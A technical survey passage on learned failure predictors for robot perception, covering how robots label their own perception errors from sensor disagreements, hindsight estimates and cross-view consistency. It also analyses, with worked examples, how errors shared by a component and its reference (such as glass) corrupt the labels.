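# Learned failure predictors for robot perception, trained on automatically detected inconsistencies

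## What a learned failure predictor is and why robots label their own mistakes

A learned failure predictor is a model that estimates how likely one of a robot's perception modules is to be wrong, or how large its error will be, from the same raw sensor data the module uses. Perception modules turn camera images and other sensor readings into information the robot can act on, such as distances, detected objects or a position on a map. The predictor learns from examples of past failures. In most of the work described here, the robot's own software finds these examples by detecting disagreements, and no person has to label them. Two sensors may give different depths for the same surface, or later data may contradict an earlier estimate. Roboticists call this approach introspective perception.

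*IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) introduced an early failure predictor for obstacle avoidance. A small ground robot was driven through several buildings and over asphalt, concrete and tile, both wet and dry. It had stereo vision, in which software finds the same point in the images from two side-by-side cameras and calculates its distance from the shift between them. This works if a surface looks the same from both positions, but a puddle shows a mirror image of whatever stands behind it, and stereo geometry places that image somewhere below the ground. The stereo system mistook reflections in water for obstacles and a reflection on floor tile for a hole. The robot also carried a Kinect, a depth camera that measures distance with its own infrared light. When the Kinect showed clear floor where the stereo system had detected an obstacle or hole, the software labelled that patch of the image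 as a false alarm. A neural network trained on these patches then picked out misleading reflections in new images. It needed only one ordinary camera, because it had to recognise reflections rather than measure distances.

Every later system has the same parts. The stereo system is the *component*, the module being monitored, and the camera image is the *raw input*. A *consistency check* compares the component's output with that of the Kinect, the *supervisory sensor*, whose readings are treated as correct. The result for each patch is a *consistency label*. The neural network is the *failure predictor*, or checker. Its output goes to a planner, the software that chooses the robot's next move. The planner can then slow the robot down, have it take another look, ask a person for help or pick a different route. The planner in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021),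 for example, compares routes using predictions of where perception will fail.

A failure predictor learns where a particular piece of software goes wrong, which is narrower than learning which images are hard. Rabiee and Biswas trained a second predictor for a different stereo algorithm and compared the two on a single scene with a shiny floor and a blank wall. Both algorithms misread the floor, but only one missed the wall, and each predictor's output matched its own algorithm's errors.

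### Why the labels are automatic and the check is not live

At first, people labeled the mistakes by hand, but robots produce too many images for this to be practical. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) points out that a self-driving car carries several cameras, each taking tens of images a second, and that a city might have hundreds of such cars. As the object detector improves, someone must look through more images to find each mistake. Hand labels also cover only the places where somebody collected them. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still tries to work around the expense of detailed human annotations of robot failures.

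A learned failure predictor is for robots that can't run the consistency check, or can't run it at the moment of decision. A robot that can run the check at that moment has little need to predict its result. For example, if the Kinect shows that the floor is clear, the robot should use the Kinect.

Robots often lack the better sensor. Rabiee and Biswas proposed fitting a few robots with the expensive sensor and copying the trained predictor to all the others. Their ideal supervisor was lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation* (2026) still gives lidar's price and power consumption as reasons to look for lighter sensors on mobile robots. Even a robot that has the better sensor cannot always use it. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so the 2019 robot could gather outdoor labels only in weak sunlight. A predictor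 trained on those labels has to judge noon glare with few or no examples of it.

In other cases the evidence comes too late for the robot to act on it. Ramanagopal and colleagues describe a car pulling out of a driveway that the detector misses at first and finds ten frames later, by which time there may have been a collision. The late detection can still supply a label for the earlier frames. Similarly, a mapping system's estimate of a landmark's position usually improves as the robot sees the landmark from more places, and this *hindsight estimate* can reveal an error made several seconds earlier.

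The reference computation may also be too slow to run while the robot is driving. Structure from motion, which reconstructs a scene in three dimensions from many overlapping photographs, and neural radiance fields, which train a neural network to reproduce photographs of a scene, can both produce more accurate depth than a robot's live stereo. Both can run on logged data after the drive.

### The formal definition

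Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective perception for mobile robots*, put the method in general form. A component is a function F. It takes raw sensor readings z and, in many cases, estimates ŷ that other modules or earlier time steps have produced, and it returns an estimate x̂ of some part of the state of the world:

x̂ = F(z, ŷ)

For software that tracks pedestrians, z is the current camera image. ŷ holds the boxes that an object detector drew around people, together with the tracker's own previous positions for them, and x̂ is where the people are now. If x is the true state, the estimate misses it by an error δ:

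x̂ = x ⊕ δ,  with δ ~ φ(z, y)

The sign ⊕ stands for addition, extended to quantities such as orientations that do not add like ordinary numbers. φ is the component's error distribution: for a given input, it says how probable each possible error is. The dependence on the input is what matters here. Engineers often assume one fixed bell curve of noise for every image, while a real stereo system may be accurate on a brick wall and badly wrong on the puddle in front of it. Because φ depends on the scene as well as on the component's settings, deriving it on paper is hard. Introspective perception learns it from data instead. It is an operation I that takes a component and yields a second function, the *introspection function*, which approximates φ:

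φ̂ = I(F)[z, ŷ]

This second function is the failure predictor. Training adjusts its parameters to bring the predicted distribution as close as possible to the errors that the consistency checks recorded. The difference is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

In practice, the predictor estimates a few numbers instead of the full distribution. For stereo depth, Rabiee and Biswas pick a tolerance α and have the predictor estimate the probability that the measured depth is too small by more than α (a phantom obstacle), too large by more than α (a missed obstacle), or within tolerance. These three probabilities are less detailed than the full distribution, but they are easier to learn and give a planner most of what it needs.

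The true error distribution depends on y, the real state of whatever the other modules estimated, but the predictor receives only their estimate ŷ. Where a predictor uses such estimates, an upstream mistake affects both the component and its failure predictor. φ is also specific to F, so any change to F changes what the predictor should output. A team that retrains its object detector has to update the failure predictor too, although Rabiee and Biswas expect that fine-tuning the old one will usually be enough after a small change.

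### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

An error distribution combines errors from different sources, which the literature sorts into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data. The sensor is noisy or part of the scene is hidden, so the input does not determine the answer. Rabiee and Biswas's examples are two types of flower that look alike and depth in a shadowed part of a scene. More training does not remove this uncertainty, though a better sensor might. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model. The input violates an assumption built into the component or, if the component is learned, lies outside what it was trained on. Their examples are a stereo algorithm applied to a textureless surface and a network trained to divide outdoor scenes into objects but used indoors.

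The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less clear than the definitions suggest. Rabiee and Biswas classify a stereo algorithm's failure on a blank wall as epistemic because the algorithm assumes texture, though it could also seem aleatoric because the image lacks the information needed for matching. By the same reasoning, the puddle is epistemic too. Later in the same paper, they describe the predictor's task as estimating the aleatoric part, which seems inconsistent with using a puddle as their main example. For a failure predictor, it seems more useful to ask whether a kind of error recurs in the training data and has visible signs in the input. Errors caused by reflections meet both conditions.

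The sorting helps distinguish failure predictors from out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data. Those detectors can catch the indoor scene, but they miss the familiar kind of image that is too dark to read. A failure predictor can learn to flag the dark image, but because it is a learned model, it has gaps of its own. To measure these gaps, the 2019 system ran each image patch through the network 20 times, with a random selection of units switched off each time, and treated a wide spread of outputs as a sign of uncertainty.

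### From self-monitoring to self-labelling

The word "introspection" first had a different meaning in robotics. In *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*, Morris (2007) wanted robots in mines, caves and sewers to monitor their own operating state, because hardware fails underground and software encounters conditions its designers did not anticipate. The thesis did not focus on perception, which it described as "a well-understood and highly addressed problem".

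In 2013 Grimmett, Paul and colleagues applied the idea to perception in *Knowing When We Don't Know*, which examines how confident classifiers are when they are wrong. In one example, five classifiers all mistook a traffic light for background, three of them with high confidence. The two that were clearly uncertain were Gaussian process classifiers, which average over the many models that fit the training data instead of relying on one. *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, a follow-up from the same group by Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, shows why this matters for decisions. Let p be the probability that something is in the way. A car that minimises expected loss drives on only if p times the loss from a collision is less than (1 − p) times the loss from a needless stop. If a collision counts as a hundred times worse, the car stops whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 1 percent.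 A classifier that misses a pedestrian but outputs p = 0.3 therefore does no harm, because the car stops anyway, whereas with p = 0.001 the car would drive on.

Judging a component by its own uncertainty has limits, because many components, especially geometric ones, do not produce probabilities, and the component must run before it can be judged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, predicted failures from the input instead. They ran a vision system on images with known answers, recorded its accuracy on each, and trained a second model to predict that accuracy from general image features such as colour and texture. The trained model can reject an image with low predicted accuracy before the vision system runs.

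Zhang and colleagues also respond to the objection that if a model can learn where the component fails, the same knowledge should be used to improve the component. They reply that many components do not learn at all, and that for those that do, knowing an answer is wrong may not help much in finding the right one. This is persuasive when there are many possible outputs. For example, a network can recognise glare on a floor without being able to estimate how far away the floor is. The argument is weaker for yes-or-no outputs, because reliably knowing that one answer is wrong reveals that the other is right. For these outputs, they claim only that the predictor can mark cases in which neither answer should be trusted.

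Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) named the approach in *Introspective Perception* and used it on a drone flying through forest with a single forward camera. When the predicted chance of failure passed 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and moved sideways or up and down for a few seconds to get a better view. The training labels were automatic, although Rabiee and Biswas later listed the method among those that need labelled failures before deployment. A stereo rig flew along during data collection, and the team scored the single-camera system by how often it agreed with stereo about which flight paths were clear. Three years later, researchers were trying to predict the failures of stereo itself.

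Other researchers obtained labels without a better sensor. *Using Self-Contradiction to Learn Confidence Measures in Stereo Vision* (Mostegel, Rumpler and colleagues, 2016) compared depth maps that one stereo algorithm had made from different viewpoints and used the contradictions as labels. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) scored a driving model by how far its choices differed from those of human drivers, so the labels came from ordinary driving. Ramanagopal and colleagues searched for missed cars by tracking objects from frame to frame and comparing the left and right images, although they trained the classifier that filtered these candidates on synthetic scenes with known answers. *IV-SLAM* (2020) extended the approach to simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a robot builds a map from camera images while working out its own position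 in it. The 2023 paper gave one definition that covered both the mapping and depth versions.

Each step away from human labels made failures easier to collect but made the labels depend more on the robot's own data. The checker could learn from the puddle because the Kinect and the stereo cameras gave different readings there, but both may miss a glass door. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) lists glass doors among the things a camera-guided robot ran into in simulated offices, and clear glass also lets through much of the light that lidars and depth cameras send out. If the component and the reference both report open space where there is glass, the patch is labeled "reliable", and the predictor learns to rate glass as safe to perceive. Labels made this way can't reveal errors that the component and the reference share.

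## How disagreement becomes a training label

As the glass door shows, a consistency label can only be as good as what the robot compares its component with. The labelling procedures differ mainly in their assumptions. The assumption may be that a better sensor is accurate, that an estimate improves as more data arrive, that an algorithm's errors change with the viewpoint, or that a car does not vanish between two video frames.

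### Another sensor as the reference

In 2019 Rabiee and Biswas built their labels from a yes-or-no question about points on the floor. The robot recorded stereo images and Kinect depth images at 30 frames a second, and the labelling software worked through the recording afterwards. For each frame, the software laid a grid of points on the ground in front of the robot. At every point it checked whether the space within 10 cm was free of obstacles, once according to the stereo system and once according to the Kinect. The two answers lead to one of four labels, in which "positive" means that the stereo system found an obstacle:

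| Kinect | Stereo | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | free | true negative | clear floor, correctly found |
| free | blocked | false positive | phantom obstacle |
| blocked | free | false negative | missed obstacle |
| blocked | blocked | true positive | real obstacle, correctly found |

Suppose one grid point lies in a puddle, 2 metres ahead of the camera and 20 cm to its left. The stereo algorithm takes a reflection for a hole and the Kinect measures flat floor, so the label is "false positive". Next, the software has to find the point in the left camera's image. If the camera looks straight ahead from a height of 30 cm, with a focal length of 500 pixels and its image centre at column 480 and row 300, the point appears at:

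column = 480 − 500 × 0.2 / 2 = 430

row = 300 + 500 × 0.3 / 2 = 375

The software cuts out the patch around this pixel and stores it with its label. The network reads patches of 100 by 100 pixels. At a distance of 2 metres, a patch covers a width of 40 cm, so it shows the 20 cm circle that the label describes and some of the surroundings. The procedure produced about 6 million patches from 1.4 km of driving, about 50 per frame.

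These labels record wrong decisions, so the software records no failure if the stereo system places a wall 5 cm too far away but the answer at every grid point stays the same. The 2023 version by Rabiee and Biswas compares distances instead. It turns each Kinect pixel into a point in space, projects that point into the left camera's image and subtracts the Kinect's distance from the stereo distance there.

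Both versions assume that the Kinect is accurate, that its position and angle relative to the cameras are known exactly, and that the paired images were taken at the same moment. If the mount twists by 2 degrees, a point 2 metres away shifts by 7 cm, which is most of the 10 cm radius. False failures would then appear along the edges of obstacles, and the predictor would learn to flag edges.

Kinect readings can also be noisy or missing at object boundaries, on reflective surfaces and beyond the sensor's range, according to *Thinking Fast, Thinking Slow* (2026), which trains small depth estimators on a public set of indoor Kinect recordings. The 2019 procedure has no label for "unknown", so unless the software skips the point, it must label a missing reading on a shiny floor as free or blocked. Either label can be false, and the same surface also causes stereo errors.

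*JustDepth* (2026) estimates depth from a camera and a radar and, during training, also predicts which pixels the radar supports. For each radar return, the method marks a vertical strip of the image. It labels a pixel 1 only if the pixel lies in a strip, a lidar reading is close by, and the lidar and radar distances agree. This part of the training excludes pixels too far from any lidar reading. The system needs these predictions only during training, but a failure predictor could learn from the same labels.

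A label can also describe a whole image. For each image, Daftry and colleagues compared their drone's single-camera system with the stereo rig on 78 candidate flight paths, each 5 metres long. The label was the fraction of paths that both systems classified the same way, as clear or not clear. If they agreed on 66 paths, the label was 66/78, or about 0.85.

The stereo result counted as the truth. That was reasonable in a forest, which has plenty of texture and little glass, but it would be riskier for a drone indoors. The score also gives every path the same weight. If the single-camera system wrongly marks the path that the drone is about to take as clear, the score falls by 1/78, the same as for a false alarm on a path that the drone would never take.

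### A later estimate as the reference

A mapping system picks out features, which are small distinctive spots such as corners, and matches them from image to image. *IV-SLAM* monitors this feature matcher. From the matches, the mapping system estimates the camera's position and the position of each feature in space. It then adjusts all of these estimates together until they fit the images as well as possible, a step called bundle adjustment. Most features still lie a little away from where the adjusted estimates would put them. This remaining distance is the reprojection error, and the labels come from it:

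ẑ = A [R | t] p

ε = z − ẑ

c = εᵀ Σ⁻¹ ε

Here p is the feature's estimated position in space, R and t describe the camera's orientation and position, and A contains the camera's focal length and image centre. Together they give ẑ, the place in the image where the feature should appear. The matcher found the feature at z. Σ describes how precisely the system can locate a feature of that size. Dividing by Σ turns the error ε into a cost c that is comparable between fine and coarse features.

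For example, the map may place a feature 4 metres in front of the camera, 0.6 metres to the right and 0.2 metres down. With a focal length of 500 pixels and the image centre at (320, 240), the feature should appear at column 320 + 500 × 0.6/4 = 395 and row 240 + 500 × 0.2/4 = 265. If the matcher found it at (398, 269), the error is (3, 4), a distance of 5 pixels. Dividing each component by its expected error and summing the squares gives 3² + 4² = 25 for a fine feature with an expected error of 1 pixel in each direction, and (3/2)² + (4/2)² = 6.25 for a coarse feature with an expected error of 2 pixels.

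These costs exist only at matched features, but the predictor has to rate every pixel. *IV-SLAM* fills the gaps with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a smooth surface from scattered values and gives its uncertainty at each point. In the simplest case, there is one feature with cost c, and the average cost elsewhere is m. At a point whose cost has a correlation of k with the feature's cost, the estimate is m + k(c − m), and a fraction 1 − k² of the original variance remains. If c = 25 and m = 5, the estimate close to the feature, where k might be 0.9, is 23, and 19 percent of the variance remains. Far away, where k might be 0.1, the estimate is 7, and 99 percent remains.

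The result is a cost map that covers the whole image. The network learns to reproduce this map using only the pixels where the Gaussian process is certain enough, so a wall without features gets no label. The smoothing also assumes that neighbouring pixels are about equally reliable. Rabiee and Biswas point out that features on one surface can have quite different errors, for instance because the system has tracked some for longer, and that the Gaussian process smooths these differences away.

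All of this depends on the camera's estimated position being about right. Suppose a bus fills most of the image as it drives past. Bundle adjustment may fit the bus, attribute its motion to the camera and leave the large errors on the buildings behind it. The labels would then be the wrong way round. *IV-SLAM* guards against this with a lidar, which the robot needs only while it collects training data. A separate lidar mapping system estimates the robot's pose, meaning its position and orientation, and the software compares the two poses:

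d = δᵀ Σ_L⁻¹ δ

The vector δ holds six differences, three in position and three in orientation, and Σ_L describes the uncertainty of the lidar pose. If the two poses differed only by the lidar system's ordinary errors, d would follow a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom and exceed 12.6 in 5 percent of frames. The software makes no labels from frames above that limit. For example, with an uncertainty of 5 cm, a difference of 10 cm in one direction gives d = (10/5)² = 4, so the software uses the frame, but a difference of 20 cm gives d = 16, so it excludes the frame.

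The lidar only filters frames and does not measure the errors of individual features, so a rough pose is enough. However, according to Rabiee and Biswas, most catastrophic mapping failures happen when the majority of matches are unreliable, and in those frames the pose is especially likely to fail the filter's test. The predictor therefore has to learn about glare and shadows mainly from frames in which they affected a minority of the features.

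The 2023 paper extends the idea to any component that updates its estimates over time. Let x̂ₜ be the component's estimate at time t, and let x̂ₛ|ₜ be its estimate of an earlier state, at time s, made with all the data up to t. The error is then approximately

δ ≈ x̂ₜ ⊖ H(x̂ₛ|ₜ)

where H carries the earlier state forward to time t and ⊖ is the subtraction that corresponds to ⊕. For an image feature, H uses the improved depth to place the feature in space, applies the camera's motion and projects the point into the new image. Rabiee and Biswas consider it reasonable to assume that the estimate of a past state becomes more accurate as time passes.

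This method catches an error only if new data can contradict the old. A perfectly flat mirror produces no contradiction, because the reflections of still objects look just like real objects behind the wall, and features on them keep small reprojection errors as the robot moves. The label "reliable" is correct for working out the robot's position, since these reflections don't move. But a planner that treated the space behind the mirror as open floor would send the robot into the glass. Real shiny floors are seldom so flat, and *IV-SLAM* did learn to rate features on surface reflections as unreliable.

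Reprojection errors can also improve the component itself. *Good Deep Features to Track* (2025) applies this idea to visual odometry, which estimates a camera's motion from its images. The method uses reprojection errors to select the features that the system tracked well, then trains the feature detection and description networks on them. This partly answers the objection that a robot should use its knowledge of failures to fix its perception, but it only works for components that can be trained.

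### The same algorithm from another viewpoint

To compare a stereo algorithm's depth maps with each other, Mostegel and colleagues needed many image pairs of the same still scene, with known camera positions. Two depth maps from almost the same place are of little use, because the algorithm tends to repeat its mistakes. They assumed that the mistakes change once the viewing direction changes by at least 10 degrees. For a point 10 metres away, the camera has to move about 1.8 metres sideways to achieve this, and a car driving straight towards the point doesn't change its viewing direction at all.

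First, the method calculates the support for each measurement. A depth map can support a point in another depth map if its cameras viewed the point from a direction more than 10 degrees away and its measurement agrees to within two standard deviations. Many similar views could still dominate the result, so the method divides viewing directions into 10-degree bins and counts each bin once. For example, twenty supporting depth maps that fall into two bins give a support of 2.

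The depth maps then vote on each pixel of the map being examined. A measurement can vote only if it has some support and is more precise than the one it votes on. If the two match within two standard deviations, the vote is positive. A negative vote requires one of two physical contradictions. In a *free-space violation*, the voting measurement places a surface between the examined camera and the point it measured. For example, the examined depth map might show a wall at 10 metres while the other measurement puts a solid surface at 6 metres on the same line. In an *occlusion*, the examined point lies between the voting camera and the surface that camera measured.

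Each vote has the weight

v = ± support / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the voting measurement in its least certain direction. For example, a measurement with σ = 0.05 metres and a support of 2 adds 2/0.05 = 40. A second one, with σ = 0.1 metres and a support of 1, contradicts the pixel and subtracts 10. The sum is +30, so the pixel gets the label "consistent". A third measurement with σ = 0.02 metres but no support has no vote. This rule matters because σ comes from a model of camera geometry and image noise, and it can be small even when the algorithm has matched the wrong points.

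Some regions of a depth map are so bad that hardly any measurements there agree. Voting leaves these regions without labels, so a last step looks for failures in them. For each pixel, the software collects the depths that the other maps would predict and takes the nearest one supported by at least three votes and a positive total. This vote is looser than the first and does not require support from another angle. If the measured depth is much nearer than the chosen one, the software labels the pixel "contradicting". For instance, if the nearest plausible surface is at 8 metres, a measurement of 3 metres would count as a failure. The software compares against near surfaces so that it rejects few correct depths.

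The labels are better evidence of failure than of success. When two depth maps contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the votes are a reasonable way to decide which, but maps that match may both be wrong in the same way. Mostegel and colleagues call consistency "a necessary but not sufficient criterion for correctness". Raising the 10-degree limit makes false "consistent" labels rarer but leaves more pixels unlabelled. The method therefore works best when the camera circles an object and produces no labels when the camera stands still.

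### Tracked objects that disappear

Object detectors need a different check, because a detector that misses a car outputs no number to subtract. Ramanagopal and colleagues looked for places where the detector should have found a car. Their first method uses a tracker, which follows a patch of the image from frame to frame and estimates where a previously detected car is now. The second uses two stereo cameras. If the detector finds a car between columns 300 and 380 of the right image, and the typical shift between the images in that area is 24 pixels, the same car should lie between columns 324 and 404 of the left image.

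The software pairs these expected boxes with the boxes the detector produced. Two boxes can form a pair if their shared area is at least half of the total area they cover. An expected box without a partner is a suspected miss. Many suspected misses are false. Suppose the tracker's box and the detector's box are both 100 pixels wide and 50 high, but the tracker has drifted 40 pixels to the side. The boxes share 60 × 50 = 3,000 pixels and cover 7,000 in total, a ratio of 0.43. The software therefore records a suspected miss, although the detector found the car. A phantom car detected in only one of the stereo images also causes a false suspected miss, because the software adds an expected box for it to the other image.

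A classifier therefore filters the suspected misses. Its input for each one is 11 numbers, such as the box's position, size and confidence, how many detections overlap it, and by how much. For tracked boxes, it also uses the length of the track. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the classifier on 12 sequences from a video game, where they knew the position of every car. Because it doesn't use the image and learned from ground-truth labels, it is more a tool for labelling recordings than a failure predictor like the one Rabiee and Biswas built. At about 5 milliseconds per frame, it is fast enough to run on a car, but there it would be a live consistency check that needs the detector's output and either a tracker or a second camera. To predict misses from the raw image, a team would have to train another network on the misses the classifier confirms.

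The procedure assumes that the detector finds each car at least once and is right when it does. A car that it never detects in any frame from either camera produces no disagreement to label. The tracker also runs forwards in time, so it finds gaps only after the first detection. It would miss the ten frames before the detector finds the car in the driveway. Running a tracker backwards through the recording could supply the missing labels. Ramanagopal and colleagues also left out phantom objects, partly because test drivers notice them easily when the car brakes or swerves for no reason.

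Newer work on object detectors still relies on ground truth. *LFA* (2026), which predicts detector errors in automated driving, pairs each detection with a ground-truth box and labels the whole frame as an error if any object has no match. Earlier methods used a score averaged over object classes, which could hide a single missed object. Ground-truth boxes can reveal a car that the detector never finds, but someone has to provide them.

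### Slow reconstructions and large models as the reference

Rabiee and Biswas proposed using slow offline methods as the reference, which has become easier to do. Several recent systems produce detailed depth maps from recordings, mostly to train new depth estimators. Software could get failure labels from such a map just by subtracting the component's live estimate from it.

One approach is to combine many measurements, since a single lidar scan covers only scattered points. *UniLiPs* (2026) accumulates the scans from a drive, separates moving objects from the fixed scene and projects the result into the camera images, which gives depth at up to 250 metres. *UniLiPs* trains the same stereo system on its own depth maps, on those from a stereo network and on those from a large model that estimates depth from a single image, then compares the results. In the long-range tests, the accumulated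 lidar also serves as the ground truth, so those tests cannot reveal errors from the accumulation.

Another approach uses only ordinary images. *EventHub* (2026) produces training data for stereo with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. It takes depth from an offline reconstruction of the scene or from Depth Anything v3, a large pretrained depth model. The reconstruction consists of small cubes, and a pixel gets high confidence if its line of sight meets them and low confidence if it passes through a hole. EventHub discards pixels with confidence below 0.75. Before this filter, the average depth error was 6.4 cm on one indoor test set. The filter makes the remaining depths safer to use, but holes are likely on blank or shiny surfaces, where a robot's stereo also tends to fail. A predictor would then get few labels for the failures it most needs to learn.

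Large pretrained models give a depth for every pixel, so they leave no such holes. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Slow* replaces the patchy Kinect readings with the output of Depth Anything V2. The model gives only relative depth, so the software rescales its output so that the 10th and 90th percentiles match those of the valid Kinect readings. If these percentiles are 0.2 and 0.8 in the model's output and 1 and 4 metres in the Kinect data, a value of 0.5 becomes 2.5 metres. The Kinect sets the overall scale, but where it has no reading, as can happen on a reflective floor, the depth comes from the model alone and the procedure does not check it.

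A model can also supply the failure labels directly. *Confidence-aware Monocular Depth Estimation for Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026) runs several stereo matching models on the same pair of images. It converts the spread of their estimates at each pixel into a confidence value and trains a small addition to a single-camera depth network to predict that value. The method needs no lidar, which would be hard to fit into a surgical camera, but it assumes that the stereo models are right when they agree.

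Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, tested this kind of assumption more closely. Their system estimates depth from one image, together with an uncertainty σ in metres. To train σ, they compare the network's depth μ with the depth d from a second network of a different design. At each pixel, training tries to reduce

(μ − d)² / (2σ²) + log σ

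The first term penalises a σ that is too small for the disagreement, and the second penalises a σ that is too large. For a single pixel, the sum is lowest when σ equals the disagreement, |μ − d|. If the networks give 20 and 21 metres, minimising the sum pushes σ towards 1 metre. If both give 20 metres and the true distance is 23 metres, it pushes σ towards zero, although the error is 3 metres.

Kim and Huang report that two such networks agree with each other more than either agrees with lidar, so the uncertainties came out too small. To correct this, they multiplied the uncertainties by a constant measured from stereo image pairs, which was 2.26 for their main network. Part of this factor comes from another term in the training, which compares the network with the older one it learns from. The constant corrects the average size of σ, but it can't reveal where the two networks share an error,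 because σ is near zero there and stays near zero when multiplied by 2.26.

Kim and Huang also trained the same network with four references on KITTI, a public driving dataset. They sorted the pixels into 20 groups by predicted uncertainty and measured how far the ratio of actual error to predicted uncertainty was from the ideal value of 1. The average difference was 0.077 with the second network as the reference, 0.181 with lidar, 0.182 with stereo and 0.197 with Depth Anything V2. On a version of the measure more sensitive to large errors, Depth Anything V2 did much worse than the second network, at 0.655 against 0.208.

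Surprisingly, lidar did not score best, but this does not mean that a second network estimates distance more accurately than a laser. The measure averages how well the predicted uncertainties fit over large groups of pixels, so an error that both networks make on one rare kind of surface would hardly change it.

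## Theory: what a predictor trained on disagreement can and cannot learn

A short calculation shows what these shared errors do to a failure predictor. To keep it simple, count the component's output on each input as either right or wrong, and let x now stand for the input, which the earlier formulas called z. Three probabilities matter:

- e(x) is the probability that the component is wrong on input x.
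- s(x), the label sensitivity, is the probability that the check reports an error when the component really is wrong.
- f(x), the label false-alarm rate, is the probability that the check reports an error when the component is right.

The label "failed" can appear in two ways. Either the component is wrong and the check catches it, or the component is right and the check raises a false alarm. The total probability of the label is

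d(x) = s(x) e(x) + f(x) (1 − e(x))

A well-trained predictor converges to d(x), the probability of disagreement, and not to e(x). Suppose it outputs p for inputs like x. The log loss, a standard training penalty for yes-or-no labels, then averages

−d log p − (1 − d) log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = d. More data of the same kind bring p closer to d, but they do not bring d closer to e. The formula is not specific to robots. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derived it for any yes-or-no labels that flip with a probability depending on both the input and the true answer. Rabiee and Biswas set the problem aside by assuming that the reference is approximately the truth. In these terms they assume s = 1 and f = 0, which makes d equal to e.

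The following numbers are invented, with f = 0.02 throughout:

| Input | e | s | Caught errors, s·e | False alarms, f·(1 − e) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.014 | 0.284 |
| Glass | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| Plain floor | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.029 |

Glass is the most dangerous of the three surfaces, with 40 times the error rate of plain floor, but the predictor rates the two as almost equally safe. About 23,000 independent examples of each surface would be needed for the difference between 0.032 and 0.029 to reach two standard errors. Even if the predictor learned that difference perfectly, its output would not justify slowing down for glass.

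Rearranging the formula makes the problem easier to see:

d(x) = f(x) + (s(x) − f(x)) e(x)

The gap between s and f determines how strongly the true error rate affects the labels. The gap is 0.88 for the puddle and the floor, and 0.03 for glass. If s equals f, the labels carry no information about e. If s is smaller than f, d falls as e rises. For example, if both sensors always see straight through the glass, s is 0 and d is 0.012, so the predictor rates glass as safer than plain floor. Menon and colleagues rule out both cases by assuming that s exceeds f for every input, but a robot's sensors may not satisfy this assumption.

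Predictors of error size have the same weakness. If the component misses the true value by δ and the reference misses it by δ′, the recorded difference is δ − δ′, and whatever the two errors have in common cancels. For example, if both errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre and are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41 metres, and the predictor overestimates the component's error. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.45 metres, less than half that of the component's error.

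### When the ranking survives

A planner that compares routes may not need the exact probability of failure, as long as the more dangerous input gets the higher score. If s and f are the same for all inputs and s is larger than f, then d increases linearly with e, and the ranking is correct. With s = 0.90 everywhere, d in the example would be 0.372 for glass, 0.284 for puddle and 0.029 for plain floor.

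Medical statistics has a similar problem, because a disease missing from a health record may be either absent or undiagnosed. Positive-unlabelled learning handles such data, where some positive examples are labelled and all other examples are unlabelled. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the field. Its *propensity score*, the probability that a positive example receives its label, is the same quantity as s(x). For a robot, the positive examples are failures, and the label "reliable" means only that no failure has been found. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) uses the term "naive method" for training on that label as though it meant success. The theory usually assumes that positive labels are never wrong, so f = 0 and d = s·e. If s is constant, the naive method still ranks examples correctly,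 and dividing its output by s recovers the true probability of failure.

In practice, s is rarely constant. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) describes how the assumption fails when the positive examples belong to several subclasses and those in some subclasses are more likely to be labelled. Puddles and glass are two such subclasses. With the numbers above, in 1,000 patches of each, the component makes 300 errors on puddles, of which the check catches 270, and 400 on glass, of which it catches 20. Puddles therefore account for 93 percent of the caught errors but only 7 percent of the missed ones, so the caught errors are a poor guide to the missed ones.

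The ranking can still be correct when sensitivity varies. Bekker and Davis describe the *probabilistic gap* assumption, under which s rises with the probability that the example is positive. For instance, a person with many symptoms of an illness is both more likely to have it and more likely to see a doctor. Because s then rises with e, so does their product. Menon and colleagues prove a related result that also allows for false alarms, assuming that labels are least reliable where the true answer is most uncertain and that some further conditions hold. They tested it on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping 30 percent of the training labels, mostly those of ambiguous digits. A classifier trained on these labels still classified 96 percent of the test images correctly.

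This model suits human annotators, who tend to make mistakes on hard examples, and it also suits some robot failures. Heavy motion blur probably makes feature matching fail more often and by larger amounts, and a check catches large errors more easily. Glass is the opposite case, because its transparency both causes the error and hides it from the reference. In the example, glass would rank above the puddle only if the check caught at least 68 percent of the errors on glass. If the check caught less than about 4 percent of them, glass would rank below plain floor.

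The damage also depends much more on where the wrong labels are than on how many there are. If glass fills 1 percent of all patches, the errors that the check misses there make only 0.4 percent of all labels wrong. That is far less than the 30 percent in the digit experiment, but it is enough to hide the most dangerous surface from the predictor.

Decisions that depend on a threshold need more than a correct ranking. Suppose a robot applies the earlier stopping threshold of about 1 percent to predicted failures. With f = 0.02, even a surface on which the component never fails gets d = 0.02, so the robot never moves. Menon and colleagues work out the correction for the simple case in which right and wrong answers flip with the same probability g(x). The error rate exceeds a threshold t exactly when

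d(x) > t + g(x) (1 − 2t)

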